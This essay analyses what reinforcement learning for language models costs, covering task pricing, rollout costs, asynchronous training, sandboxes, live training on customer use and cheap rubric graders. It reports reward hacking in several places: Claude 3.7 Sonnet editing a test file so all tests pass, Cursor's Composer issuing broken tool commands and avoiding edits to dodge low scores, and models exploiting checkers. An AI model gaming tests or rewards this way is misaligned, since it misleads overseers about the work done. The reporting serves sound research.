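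SWE-smith, a related method, starts from a working program and introduces bugs, for example by deleting a loop or asking a model to add a subtle error. A bug becomes a task if it makes at least one existing test fail. One set of tests can therefore produce many tasks, with no expert writing any of them. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. This approach works for software because programmers routinely write tests for their own purposes, while few other professions produce anything similar.

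### What laboratories pay for a task

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a training task costs between $200 and $2,000. One had heard of a price of $20,000, which would be rare and would be for an especially complex software engineering task. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, and contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

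A good deal of this money is spent on testing the checker. Builders look for ways a model could collect the reward without doing the work, such as reading a later version of the program that already contains the fix, and one founder said that this takes many rounds. Some builders also ask a second person to solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible. Buyers want a task that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop it when the pass rate reaches about 70%.

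Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Tasks were still a small expense compared with computing power, though the two figures come from different companies.

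Chinese prices from later in 2026 fall in a similar range. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("The ferocious AI data companies") reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar) for one record of how a user behaved in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a record of a complete piece of work. The comparison is loose because a record doesn't necessarily include a verifier. A developer might use it only as an example for the model to imitate.

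### Should a task cost as much as the computing power?

Erdil and colleagues wrote their essay for Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion that laboratories should pay more for them. Their argument starts from the length of a rollout. An average attempt at a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, took about 20,000 tokens. In August 2025, in their experience, tasks for the most advanced models already took about 100,000. They cited Epoch AI's observation that lengths were growing fivefold a year and projected 500,000 tokens within a year. At Grok 4's price, the sum is

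500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per task in one training run

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the task's life

They argue that if the developer spends $2,400 on computing power for each task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100, and they compare this to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They expected laboratories to raise spending on tasks and computing power in proportion, and to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

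The arithmetic supports the claim that costly rollouts make good tasks a better investment. With $2,400 of computing power, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so the expensive task is the better buy if it teaches the model more than 1.76 times as much. If the computing power cost only $100, the expensive task would have to teach more than 10.5 times as much. But Erdil and colleagues give no measurements showing that a $2,000 task teaches even 1.76 times as much as a $100 one.

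The inputs are also debatable. Erdil and colleagues attribute the figure of 64 attempts per question to DeepSeek-R1, but it comes from DeepSeekMath. DeepSeek-R1 made 16 attempts per question, which would lower the lifetime cost to $600. The $15 price includes any profit xAI makes. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the real cost because a company could sell the same computing power to customers, which is reasonable only if there is enough demand for it.

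A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a much lower figure for a hard software task. It assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. A reader objected that this seemed too low by a factor of 10 to 100, which would put the cost between $100 and $100,000. These estimates differ too much to establish a reasonable price for a task.

The Mechanize calculation also leaves out the cost of each check. This hardly matters for software, where 320 test runs at one cent each would add $3.20. But if each of the 320 rollouts needed a $10 check, checking would cost $3,200, more than the computing power. When checks are this expensive, the developer would do better to spend extra money on a cheaper way to check than on a more elaborate task.

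Halfway through the forecast year, the usual price range reported by Barber and Denain stopped at $2,000. Typical prices had not yet reached the forecast of a few thousand dollars, although prices for the best tasks were close. Barber and Denain's interviews are too early to show what American laboratories paid by August 2026. Huxiu's price of about $1,400 for a complete work record dates from that November, but it comes from a different market and is for a somewhat different product.

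Erdil and colleagues also predicted that companies would stop relying on automatic generation and low-paid contractors to make tasks and would use full-time experts instead. Some of this has happened. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data") reports that the data company Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time. But automatic generation has not disappeared. Kourabi and Patel expected laboratories to mine existing code and add artificial bugs to it, and DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks are the kind of large, automatically extracted collection that the Mechanize essay predicted laboratories would abandon.

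### When a check misses the defect

These prices are for checking particular features of an output. If an output has a defect elsewhere, verifying it costs more than the quoted price.

Training data is itself hard to check. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth five million yuan that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was careful work and the other 95% was filler, so a buyer who read only the beginning would have been satisfied. In response, buyers run ablation experiments, where they train a model with and without one supplier's data and compare the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. This is a much better check than reading a sample, but it requires training runs.

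John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks hidden defects of this sort are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field. He takes Christiano to believe that verifying a solution is generally easy, and that people can therefore safely delegate difficult work to AI systems and check the results.

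Wentworth argues against this using the things in his own house. If he picked a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator at random and researched it thoroughly, he expects he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them in the shop, so they didn't affect what he bought, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and it takes some thought to connect the two.

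In his software example, a contractor delivers a large amount of C code, and the customer wants to know whether it does the right thing and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle be used to check both by proving statements about the code. But he argues that stating the requirements precisely enough for the tools would take at least as much work as writing the code, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions.

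Christiano did not reply in the discussion below the essay, but several other people defended the view attributed to him. One, who said he shared Christiano's position on this point, answered that the claim is only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. A keyboard's hidden flaws would count against the claim only if finding them took more work than making a better keyboard from scratch. Another said he can tell whether a bottle is watertight but has no idea how to make one. A third thought Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who considers it hard to verify whether a job candidate is any good.

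Wentworth responded that people can easily outsource the properties they can check, so the ones they can't check become the main obstacle. He added that in AI safety, one essential property that nobody can verify would be enough to cause a disaster.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The comparative claim is that checking an output takes less work than producing it, while Wentworth's examples concern the total work needed to catch every important problem. Carefully inspecting a refrigerator could take far less work than designing one and still take far more than any shopper will do.

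Reuse also weakens Wentworth's example of the C code. Suppose the program costs $1,000 to write and a formal specification costs $2,000. A customer who needs one program should not pay for the specification, but a developer who used it to score 320 rollouts would pay $6.25 per rollout. So a check that isn't worth buying for one program can still be worth buying for training, provided that the specification describes what people want.

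### Testing the argument on software

Software tests often fail to capture what people want. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and that an audit of 138 of its problems found material faults in 82 (59.4%). Those 138 may not be typical of the whole benchmark, but human reviewers had already screened its problems (hence "Verified") and missed many serious faults.

Sound tests can also be too narrow. Patel and Kourabi warn that heavy use of unit tests teaches a model to pass tests rather than write good code. They mention an outside evaluator who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, edited the test file to make every test pass. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees observed that some programs that pass the same tests are better designed than others. Checking the design too would require a programmer's time on every rollout, or a rubric that captures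 good design.

These cases support Wentworth's claim that easy checks miss important properties, but they don't show that the checks are useless for training. Barber and Denain report that training on coding tasks has produced demonstrated improvements, and the auditors found the faults once they were paid to look. It is unknown whether the audit took less work than writing better problems.

How hard it is to check code also depends on what is being checked. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay gave examples from his own work. When a colleague writes only the next step of something the participant is building, he would often rather have written it himself. When the colleague finishes the whole piece, he can review it much faster than he could have built it. It is harder to judge whether the feature was the right one to build, and the answer may come only after users have had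 it for a few months. Unit tests can't show this, so a task can be easy to verify as programming but hard to verify as product design.

### Testing it on an air conditioner

Wentworth and Christiano had already tried to settle a narrower version of the dispute by experiment. Many portable air conditioners have one hose, which blows hot air out of the window, so the room draws in warm air from outside to replace it. A second hose avoids this by supplying the machine with outside air. Wentworth thought the single-hose design was so inefficient that buyers would reject it if they understood the problem.

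Before the test, Wentworth registered a prediction that a second hose would increase the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures by at least 50%, and most likely by about 100%. Christiano predicted 33% to 43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) describes how Wentworth fitted his own machine with a second hose made of cardboard and hung thermometers around the room. The temperature difference, the measure both men had chosen, grew by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either had predicted.

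Wentworth then argued that the measure was flawed. With the machine switched off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because neighbouring rooms kept it cool. He therefore compared the indoor temperatures with those in the switched-off test. On high fan, the machine had cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, about the factor of two he had expected.

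Wentworth acknowledges that that answer depends on a choice he made after seeing the results. Another plausible correction, subtracting the 13.1°F from each outdoor-indoor difference, gives 5.6°F with one hose and 9.1°F with two, a ratio of about 1.6. On low fan, the same method gives about 1.3. The outdoor temperature also changed during the day, and Wentworth doubted that the room had reached a steady temperature in any of the tests.

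Wentworth concluded that the second hose was obviously worth having, since hoses sell for about $20 and the machines for $300 to $500. Readers disagreed. One, who had designed consumer products, said that a cheap part can greatly affect packaging, price category and the rest of the design, and that shops already sell two-hose models to people who want them. The reader also said that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature on a hot day. Wentworth replied that manufacturers could profitably sell the worse design because buyers failed to notice the difference.

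The experiment therefore supports one side on comfort and the other on efficiency. Anyone can verify within an hour or so that the machine makes a room comfortable, without knowing how to build one. Measuring its efficiency took a dozen or so thermometers and most of a day, after an earlier attempt had gone wrong, and people still disagreed about the result. An AI system that designed air conditioners and was rewarded for the comfort of people in the room would have little incentive to add the second hose. Rewarding it for efficiency would require a better test than Wentworth's, repeated for every design, or a simulator already checked against real machines.

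## Cost accounts: what reinforcement learning at the scale of real use would require

A developer with a free and perfect verifier still has to pay for the attempts. Agents in real use now work for hours or days, rent servers and run experiments, and a single job can cost thousands of dollars. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that reinforcement learning at the resource scale of deployment "won't generally be viable". Greenblatt was discussing whether models could learn to do AI research, where much of the skill lies in deciding which expensive experiments to run. In Greenblatt's trials, a model used computing power inefficiently and lost a lot of time waiting for results.

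A customer who needs a large program rewritten pays for one attempt and gets a program. A developer who trains on the same job pays for a group of attempts, and for groups on thousands of other jobs, but gets only a score from each attempt. If the verifier only passes or fails the attempt, that score carries at most one bit. Spending $100,000 on one attempt can therefore make sense for the customer even when a group of 64, at $6.4 million, doesn't make sense for the developer.

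Long attempts also delay the score. If each attempt takes a week and the developer waits for every batch to finish, the model gets 52 updates a year. The developer can update more often by not waiting, but each update will then use attempts made by an older version of the model.

A developer with $1 billion who needs 100,000 attempts can still spend $10,000 on each, far more than most uses of AI cost today. The argument therefore applies to the largest jobs. It will probably continue to apply to them as prices fall, because some customers will be able to spend more on a single job than a developer can spend on each of 100,000 attempts.

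### Two jobs at their usage prices

Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test how well models can hack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, although the builders had planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the newer model's median as $168 and 15.4 hours. A group of 64 such attempts would cost

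64 × $168 = $10,752

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much larger job. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and about $100,000 at usage prices, so a group would cost

64 × $100,000 = $6.4 million

| Job and model | One attempt | Time | Group of 64 | Groups for $1 billion |
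|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (median) | $168 | 15.4 hours | $10,752 | About 93,000 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra (median) | $429 | 42.6 hours | $27,456 | About 36,000 |
| HAWK attack, Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | About 60 hours | $6.4 million | 156 |

These sums are illustrations calculated by multiplying customer prices, and they don't describe any training that OpenAI or Anthropic did. A developer's own costs would be lower by whatever profit the price includes. For comparison, the Mechanize essay gave $480 as the cost of the computing power for 64 attempts at a software task.

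A run the size of DeepSeek's, with 5.3 million attempts, would cost about $895 million at the Zero Energy price of $168 per attempt, or about 5% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. At the HAWK price of $100,000 per attempt, it would cost $532 billion. But useful runs can be much smaller. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for about 1,000 steps of 128 attempts, or 128,000 attempts in all, which would cost $21.5 million at the Zero Energy price and $12.8 billion at the HAWK price. On these figures, a leading laboratory could afford RL on hacking tasks like Zero Energy but not on research projects like the HAWK attack.

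Both jobs would have other problems as training tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so nearly every group of attempts would have uniform scores, and the model would learn nothing from them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and would have learned just as little. A developer would have to build networks of intermediate difficulty, and AISI needed five months to build this one. In the HAWK work, a researcher occasionally guided the model, and a training run would have to provide that guidance in every attempt or do without it.

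The HAWK attack is fairly easy to check, because a program can carry it out from start to finish. For about the same price, Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that this attack was correct. At that rate, they would need about five years to check a group of 64 attempts. They would get faster, since they were not cryptographers and had to learn the subject first, but human checking would still be a serious obstacle even if the attempts cost nothing.

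### Updating the model while attempts are running

In the simplest kind of training, the model makes a batch of attempts and is updated only after the last one finishes. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which making the attempts took from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step. Much of that time can be spent waiting. *WAR* (2026) cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median one. The chips that handled the shorter responses sit idle until it finishes. Grouping attempts makes the wait worse, because the developer can't compute a group's average score until the slowest attempt has been scored.

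Most developers of long-running agents therefore use *asynchronous training*. Some chips generate attempts continuously, while others update the model whenever enough scored attempts have arrived. This keeps the chips busier, but an attempt may begin under one version of the model and end after several updates. The number of updates made during an attempt is its *staleness*, or policy lag.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, give a formula for the average lag in a system that starts some attempts ahead of need and sends out new versions of the model only at intervals:

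average lag = extra batches started ahead + (updates per release − 1) / 2

With two extra batches and a new release after every three updates, the average lag is 2 + 1 = 3 updates. Starting more attempts ahead keeps the chips busy during long jobs, but it increases the lag of every attempt.

Staleness matters because the training formula assumes that the current model made the attempt. If an older version made it, the developer can correct for the difference by weighting each token by a ratio:

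ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the older model

If the older version chose a command with probability 0.2 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.4, the ratio is 2. The ratio for a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a total of about 21,000, and that one attempt would outweigh all the others in the batch. Hou and colleagues therefore correct each token separately and ignore any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.2 to 4 in their programming runs). When they trained with the standard group method without this safeguard, performance collapsed after about 160 steps.

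Milder staleness makes training take longer. In mathematics experiments, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that models learned more slowly at first when training allowed attempts with a larger lag. In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk about work at the London company General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor (2026) said that, in their experience, a lag of up to eight updates was normally acceptable. If eight were a general limit, it would cap the number of updates a developer could make.

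| Length of one attempt | Updates a year if each batch must finish first | Updates a year with a lag of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4 hours (Zero Energy) | 569 | About 4,550 |
| 60 hours (HAWK) | 146 | About 1,170 |
| One week | 52 | 417 |
| One month | 12 | 96 |

DeepSeek's run had 10,400 updates, which would take almost nine years at 60 hours per attempt and a lag of eight. The 1,000 steps in Hou and colleagues' run would take about ten months, which is slow but possible. They would also cost $12.8 billion, so money would be a tighter limit than time.

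Some methods tolerate far more lag. Evolution strategies, for example, create many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy and move the model towards the copies that did well. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports training agents this way on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Accuracy fell only slightly even when every score was stale. But the method saves waiting time by using more attempts, since it must score many copies, and this makes it a poor fit for jobs like the HAWK attack.

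A developer can also interrupt slow attempts. *Iris* (2026) describes a web-search agent whose training keeps the completed turns of an unfinished session and lets the updated model continue from there. This requires starting about twice as many attempts as each update needs.

### How long training attempts have become

Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* was written when attempts in training ran to between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. It discusses hopes of reaching 1 million to 100 million, but leans towards pessimism. One reason is that OpenAI had said it trained Deep Research on browsing tasks. The essay reads this as suggesting that RL was making models more robust at the separate parts of a long job, and that prompting and a longer running time then enabled them to complete the whole job.

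Wang and colleagues at Alibaba have since come close to the lower end of that range. They trained Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, on software jobs that took hours and about 700,000 tokens per attempt. Its score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building whole software projects, rose from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 updates. As a batch nears its end, their system moves chips from making attempts to updating the model, while the last attempts continue. In tests with a smaller model, this made training 1.2 to 1.9 times faster than two standard arrangements.

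So a developer can run RL on jobs that last for hours, and the model improves. These jobs are still small beside the HAWK attack, which cost roughly 10,000 times as much. At the Mechanize essay's price of $15 per million tokens, 700,000 tokens would cost $10.50, and the true figure is lower because the count includes text that the model reread at each turn. The result also doesn't show whether shorter, cheaper tasks would have produced the same six-point gain.

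### Sandboxes and the time that tests take

Developers run agents that write software in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments with their own files and programs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to supply them. The agent tries to fix a bug in one sandbox. When it stops, the system extracts its changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there, so that nothing else the agent left in the first can affect the score.

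Over two weeks in October 2026, Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. A later expansion reached 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes, though these were unusually small. Requests came in bursts. When two runs started together, they requested 132 sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8. In one campaign, 12 of 39 runs had trouble getting sandboxes. Counting retries, only about 70% of attempts to start an agent session obtained a sandbox.

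In three of the four campaigns, Yan and colleagues put the cost of the sandboxes at 1.7% to 4.0% of the cost of the AI chips. But in the same campaigns, the chips that updated the model spent 65% to 78% of each step waiting for scored attempts. To find the cause, the researchers traced 3,734 steps and identified the attempt that ended each wait. Getting a sandbox for the agent accounted for at most 0.9% of step time. Running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% with one set of tests and 38% with two. A check that costs almost nothing can therefore take up a substantial part of a training run's time, although the developer could use the idle chips for something else.

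Small delays also add up. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) projects that a difference of 19 seconds per attempt would add thousands of hours of machine time to a large run. Over 5.3 million attempts, the difference is about 28,000 hours.

The same tests can give different results when run at this scale. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions under different conditions, and 15 got different results, including 11 when the sandbox had no outward network access. Before training, they now check that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty one fails.

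Amazon's figures come from fairly ordinary bug fixes and a 35-billion-parameter model, and most of the runs used 16 chips. They are good evidence that outside resources are a minor expense for such tasks. The costs would be very different for an agent that trains other models or orders laboratory work.

### Making fewer attempts at each task

Since the group multiplies the cost of every task, the obvious way to reduce that cost is to use a smaller group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of RL for teams of agents, describes large groups as impractical at industrial costs unless engineers can reduce those costs.

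Hou and colleagues make just one attempt at each task. With no group average to compare it against, they return to using a *value model*, a second network that predicts the score, which *DeepSeekMath* had replaced. If the value model predicts 0.3 and the attempt earns 1, the attempt did 0.7 better than expected. No attempt has to wait for the rest of a group to finish. Training with single attempts raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for groups of eight with the same safeguard against staleness. The method was also used in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

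At HAWK prices, the method cuts the cost of one task from $6.4 million to $100,000, but the overall saving is smaller. Each update in the experiment still used 128 attempts, spread over 128 tasks instead of 16, and would still cost $12.8 million. The method makes better use of the attempts and shortens the wait, but learning still takes a great many of them. It also raises the cost of building tasks per attempt, because each task gets fewer attempts. A $2,000 task used in five rounds costs $400 per attempt instead of $6.25.

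A value model can also provide a signal before an attempt is over. If it gives a week-long project a 30% chance of success on Monday evening and 50% on Tuesday evening, the developer can immediately give Tuesday's work a reward of 0.2. Taylor and Taylor suggest this for attempts that take too long to wait for, and note that the drawback is bias in the value model. If the model overrates projects with tidy notes, the agent will learn to write tidy notes. In effect, the value model becomes a proxy verifier, and it can only learn what success looks like from attempts that someone has paid to finish.

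### Restarting halfway and giving partial credit

A developer can avoid regenerating the same opening by saving an attempt at some midpoint and repeating only the remainder. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) tests a version of this. The model grades its worst attempts part by part, identifies a turning point and tries again from there. On ScienceWorld, the longest of the tasks, a retry took 22% as much generation as an original attempt, and a training step took 11% less time than in ordinary RL. On shorter tasks, the extra grading and reflection made each step 1.6 to 2.4 times slower.

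If 63 of the 64 HAWK attempts were restarts at 22% of the full price, the cost of the group would fall from $6.4 million to about $1.5 million, which is still far too high. The 22% figure comes from ScienceWorld attempts that were only about 33 turns and 4,000 tokens long, so it may not hold for a 60-hour job.

All the restarts share the same steps before the midpoint, so comparing them teaches the model nothing about its choices in those steps. Restarting also requires restoring the environment exactly. Wang and colleagues could not do this in general, because the programs that ran their agents had no way to save and resume a live session. It is also impossible to return a live website or a chemical reaction to an earlier state.

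Partial credit makes each attempt more useful for training, though no cheaper to run. In pass-or-fail training, an agent that runs out of time with 80% of a program working gets the same zero as one that wrote nothing. Wang and colleagues keep the agent's files when time runs out and score whatever they can assess. If the grading system fails, they leave the attempt unscored, because a zero would penalize the model for a failure it didn't cause.

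Scoring unfinished work works well for software projects, where a test suite can measure how much of the program runs correctly. It would work poorly for the HAWK attack, where one agent wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A grader could easily have made the same mistake and taught the model to abandon good ideas early.

The developer can also begin with short attempts and lengthen them as the model improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this with agents that research questions online, because an untrained agent that has gone wrong mostly wastes any extra turns. This reduces the cost of the early stages, but the final stage still costs the full amount unless the model has already learned enough from short attempts to handle long ones.

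### Letting a cheap attempt direct an expensive experiment

Greenblatt qualified the remark about deployment scale in two ways: skill might carry over fairly easily from smaller tasks, and in some training a model could use resources many times more expensive than the attempt itself.

Suppose a model writes $10 worth of tokens and orders an experiment that costs $1,000. A group of 64 such attempts then costs $64,640, and $10 million pays for about 155 groups. That is enough to give the model some practice in choosing an experiment, deciding how large to make it and stopping it when it goes badly. If the model later directed $100,000 worth of experiments for a customer, it would have trained at about 1% of that scale, compared with 0.01% if it had practiced with tokens alone.

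The saving comes from keeping each attempt short. With few decisions in an attempt, it is easier to tell which one caused a good or bad score. Each experiment still costs the same. Attempts in the same group may request the same experiment, in which case the developer could pay for it once and share the result. But outside resources would cost 100 times as much as the tokens, the reverse of today's proportions. In Amazon's runs, they cost at most 4% as much as the AI chips. An experiment that takes a week also delays the score by a week, however quickly the model wrote the request.

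### Learning from attempts that customers have paid for

Every day, customers pay for a deployed model's attempts at tasks, at the scale of real use. If a developer can turn customers' reactions into rewards, the only extra expense of training on those attempts is processing the data and updating the model.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, trains its Composer model on real use through reinforcement learning. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied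 replies fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simpler version for code suggestions. The user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion is the reward, and the new model is deployed only if users accept its suggestions more often than the old model's.

Live use includes vague requests, changes of mind and people's actual preferences, which a sandbox cannot reproduce at any budget. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a user's computer than the user.

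The feedback is noisy, however. A user may keep a faulty edit because the fault hasn't appeared yet, or may complain about a problem the model didn't cause. Cursor needs large batches to make progress and has enough short sessions to fill them. Jobs the size of the HAWK attack are much rarer. If customers ran a thousand a year, the developer would get only a thousand noisy scores in that time. Each customer would also normally submit a job once, so there would be no groups of attempts at the same job, and the developer would need something like a value model.

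Users' reactions are also a proxy for good work, and Composer learned to exploit them. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by issuing broken commands when it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the decline in editing and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are less likely to succeed in live use, since real users object when their work doesn't get done. Their argument applies only to faults that users can see.

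Longer jobs would make the method harder still to use. Most Composer users respond within an hour, so Cursor can train almost entirely on attempts by the current version. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work alone for longer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A 60-hour job would span 12 of Cursor's five-hour cycles, so the developer would have to update the model less often or train on attempts by much older versions.

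Live training also raises a privacy problem, because it uses customers' code, documents and conversations, and the customers with the largest jobs may have the most to keep secret. More broadly, Interconnects compares models that learn continuously from their users with the feeds of apps like TikTok, and warns that a more capable system with access to private conversations could influence people far more strongly.

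The users also bear the risk of the model's experiments. RL depends on variation between attempts, so the model sometimes has to try things that turn out badly. If an agent deletes a database in a sandbox, it gets a low score and the developer starts a new sandbox, but if it does this on a customer's system, the customer loses the data. Testing each new version before release, as Cursor does, can reveal that a model has become worse in general, but it cannot rule out a single harmful attempt. A developer can make live training safer by restricting what the agent may try, but the model then learns less about the options it never takes.

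## Experiments that train on cheaper, less accurate verifiers

A developer may be able to afford to generate a model's attempts but not to check them. The theory of random errors predicts that a cheap, fairly accurate verifier will often be better value than an expensive, perfect one, if the model can't learn to trigger the verifier's errors. Researchers test this by training copies of one model with different verifiers and then scoring every copy with a verifier they trust. In much of this work, a language model grades the outputs against rubrics.

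### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric is a yes-or-no question for the grading model. It has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should do and negative for a fault. OpenAI's medical test HealthBench turns the verdicts into a reward as follows:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Suppose a patient describes a sudden, severe headache, and the grader gives the model's answer these verdicts:

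| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care | +8 | Met |
| Asks about fever, a stiff neck or a recent injury | +4 | Not met |
| Explains any medical terms | +3 | Met |
| Recommends a prescription drug | −5 | Met |

The reward is (8 + 3 − 5) / 15 = 0.40. If the grader had overlooked the drug, it would have been 11/15, or 0.73. PRBench, a similar test of legal and financial tasks, rescales the total so it always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, the same answer would earn (6 + 5) / (15 + 5) = 0.55.

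Training compares each answer with the others in its group, so a grading error pushes the model in the wrong direction only if it changes how the answers compare. If a grader ticks "explains any medical terms" for all eight answers in a group, it adds 3/15 to every reward, and subtracting the group average removes that increase. The model doesn't learn to explain medical terms, but the error does no other harm. By contrast, a grader that overlooks the drug in only three of the eight answers gives those three an unearned advantage.

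A poor rubric can also make the trained model worse, and a more accurate grader cannot make up for a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which medical models scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer, and 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

### Grading for $0.45 instead of $133.20

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how cheap the grader can be. Most of them work at Handshake AI, a data company with an interest in the answer because rubrics are easier to sell if grading with them is cheap.

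The researchers first compared the verdicts of 52 models with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an expensive Anthropic model. Agreement ranged from 51% to 95.5%. They picked 12 of these models as graders and used them to train three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained all three on 3,600 medical tasks from HealthBench and, in separate runs, trained the largest on 225 legal tasks and 269 financial ones. Each training step used eight answers to each of 120 tasks, so a medical run of about 100 steps needed about 96,000 graded answers. Three expensive reference graders, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models on tasks held back from training. The whole study took over 11,000 GPU-hours.

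Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $99.70 with GPT-5.5, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, and $0.08 with OpenAI's GPT oss 20B. At those rates, grading a run of 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $43 with Gemma 4 26B. The two expensive models were used with a more careful procedure, grading one criterion per request instead of up to three. Claude Opus 4.6 used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, so most of the saving came from the lower price per token.

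The table gives some of the medical results. A perfect score is 1, and agreement is with the reference graders on hard tasks.

| Grader used in training | Agreement | 8B model, hard tasks | 8B model, mixed tasks | 1.7B model, hard tasks | 1.7B model, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
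| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Across the three subjects, 8-billion-parameter models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the grader scored an average of 1.0 points out of 100 lower than those trained with the best grader tested, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement led to a gap of 2.7 points and 82% of the improvement. The two choices cut grading costs by 98.8% and 99.7%, respectively, compared with the reference graders.

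That comparison does not include the $133.20 grader. Plesner and colleagues trained no model on a reference grader because it would have cost too much. They did train with Grok 4.20, one of the expensive graders. In the screening test, it cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B but about an eighth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. The most accurate graders might have produced better models than any in the table.

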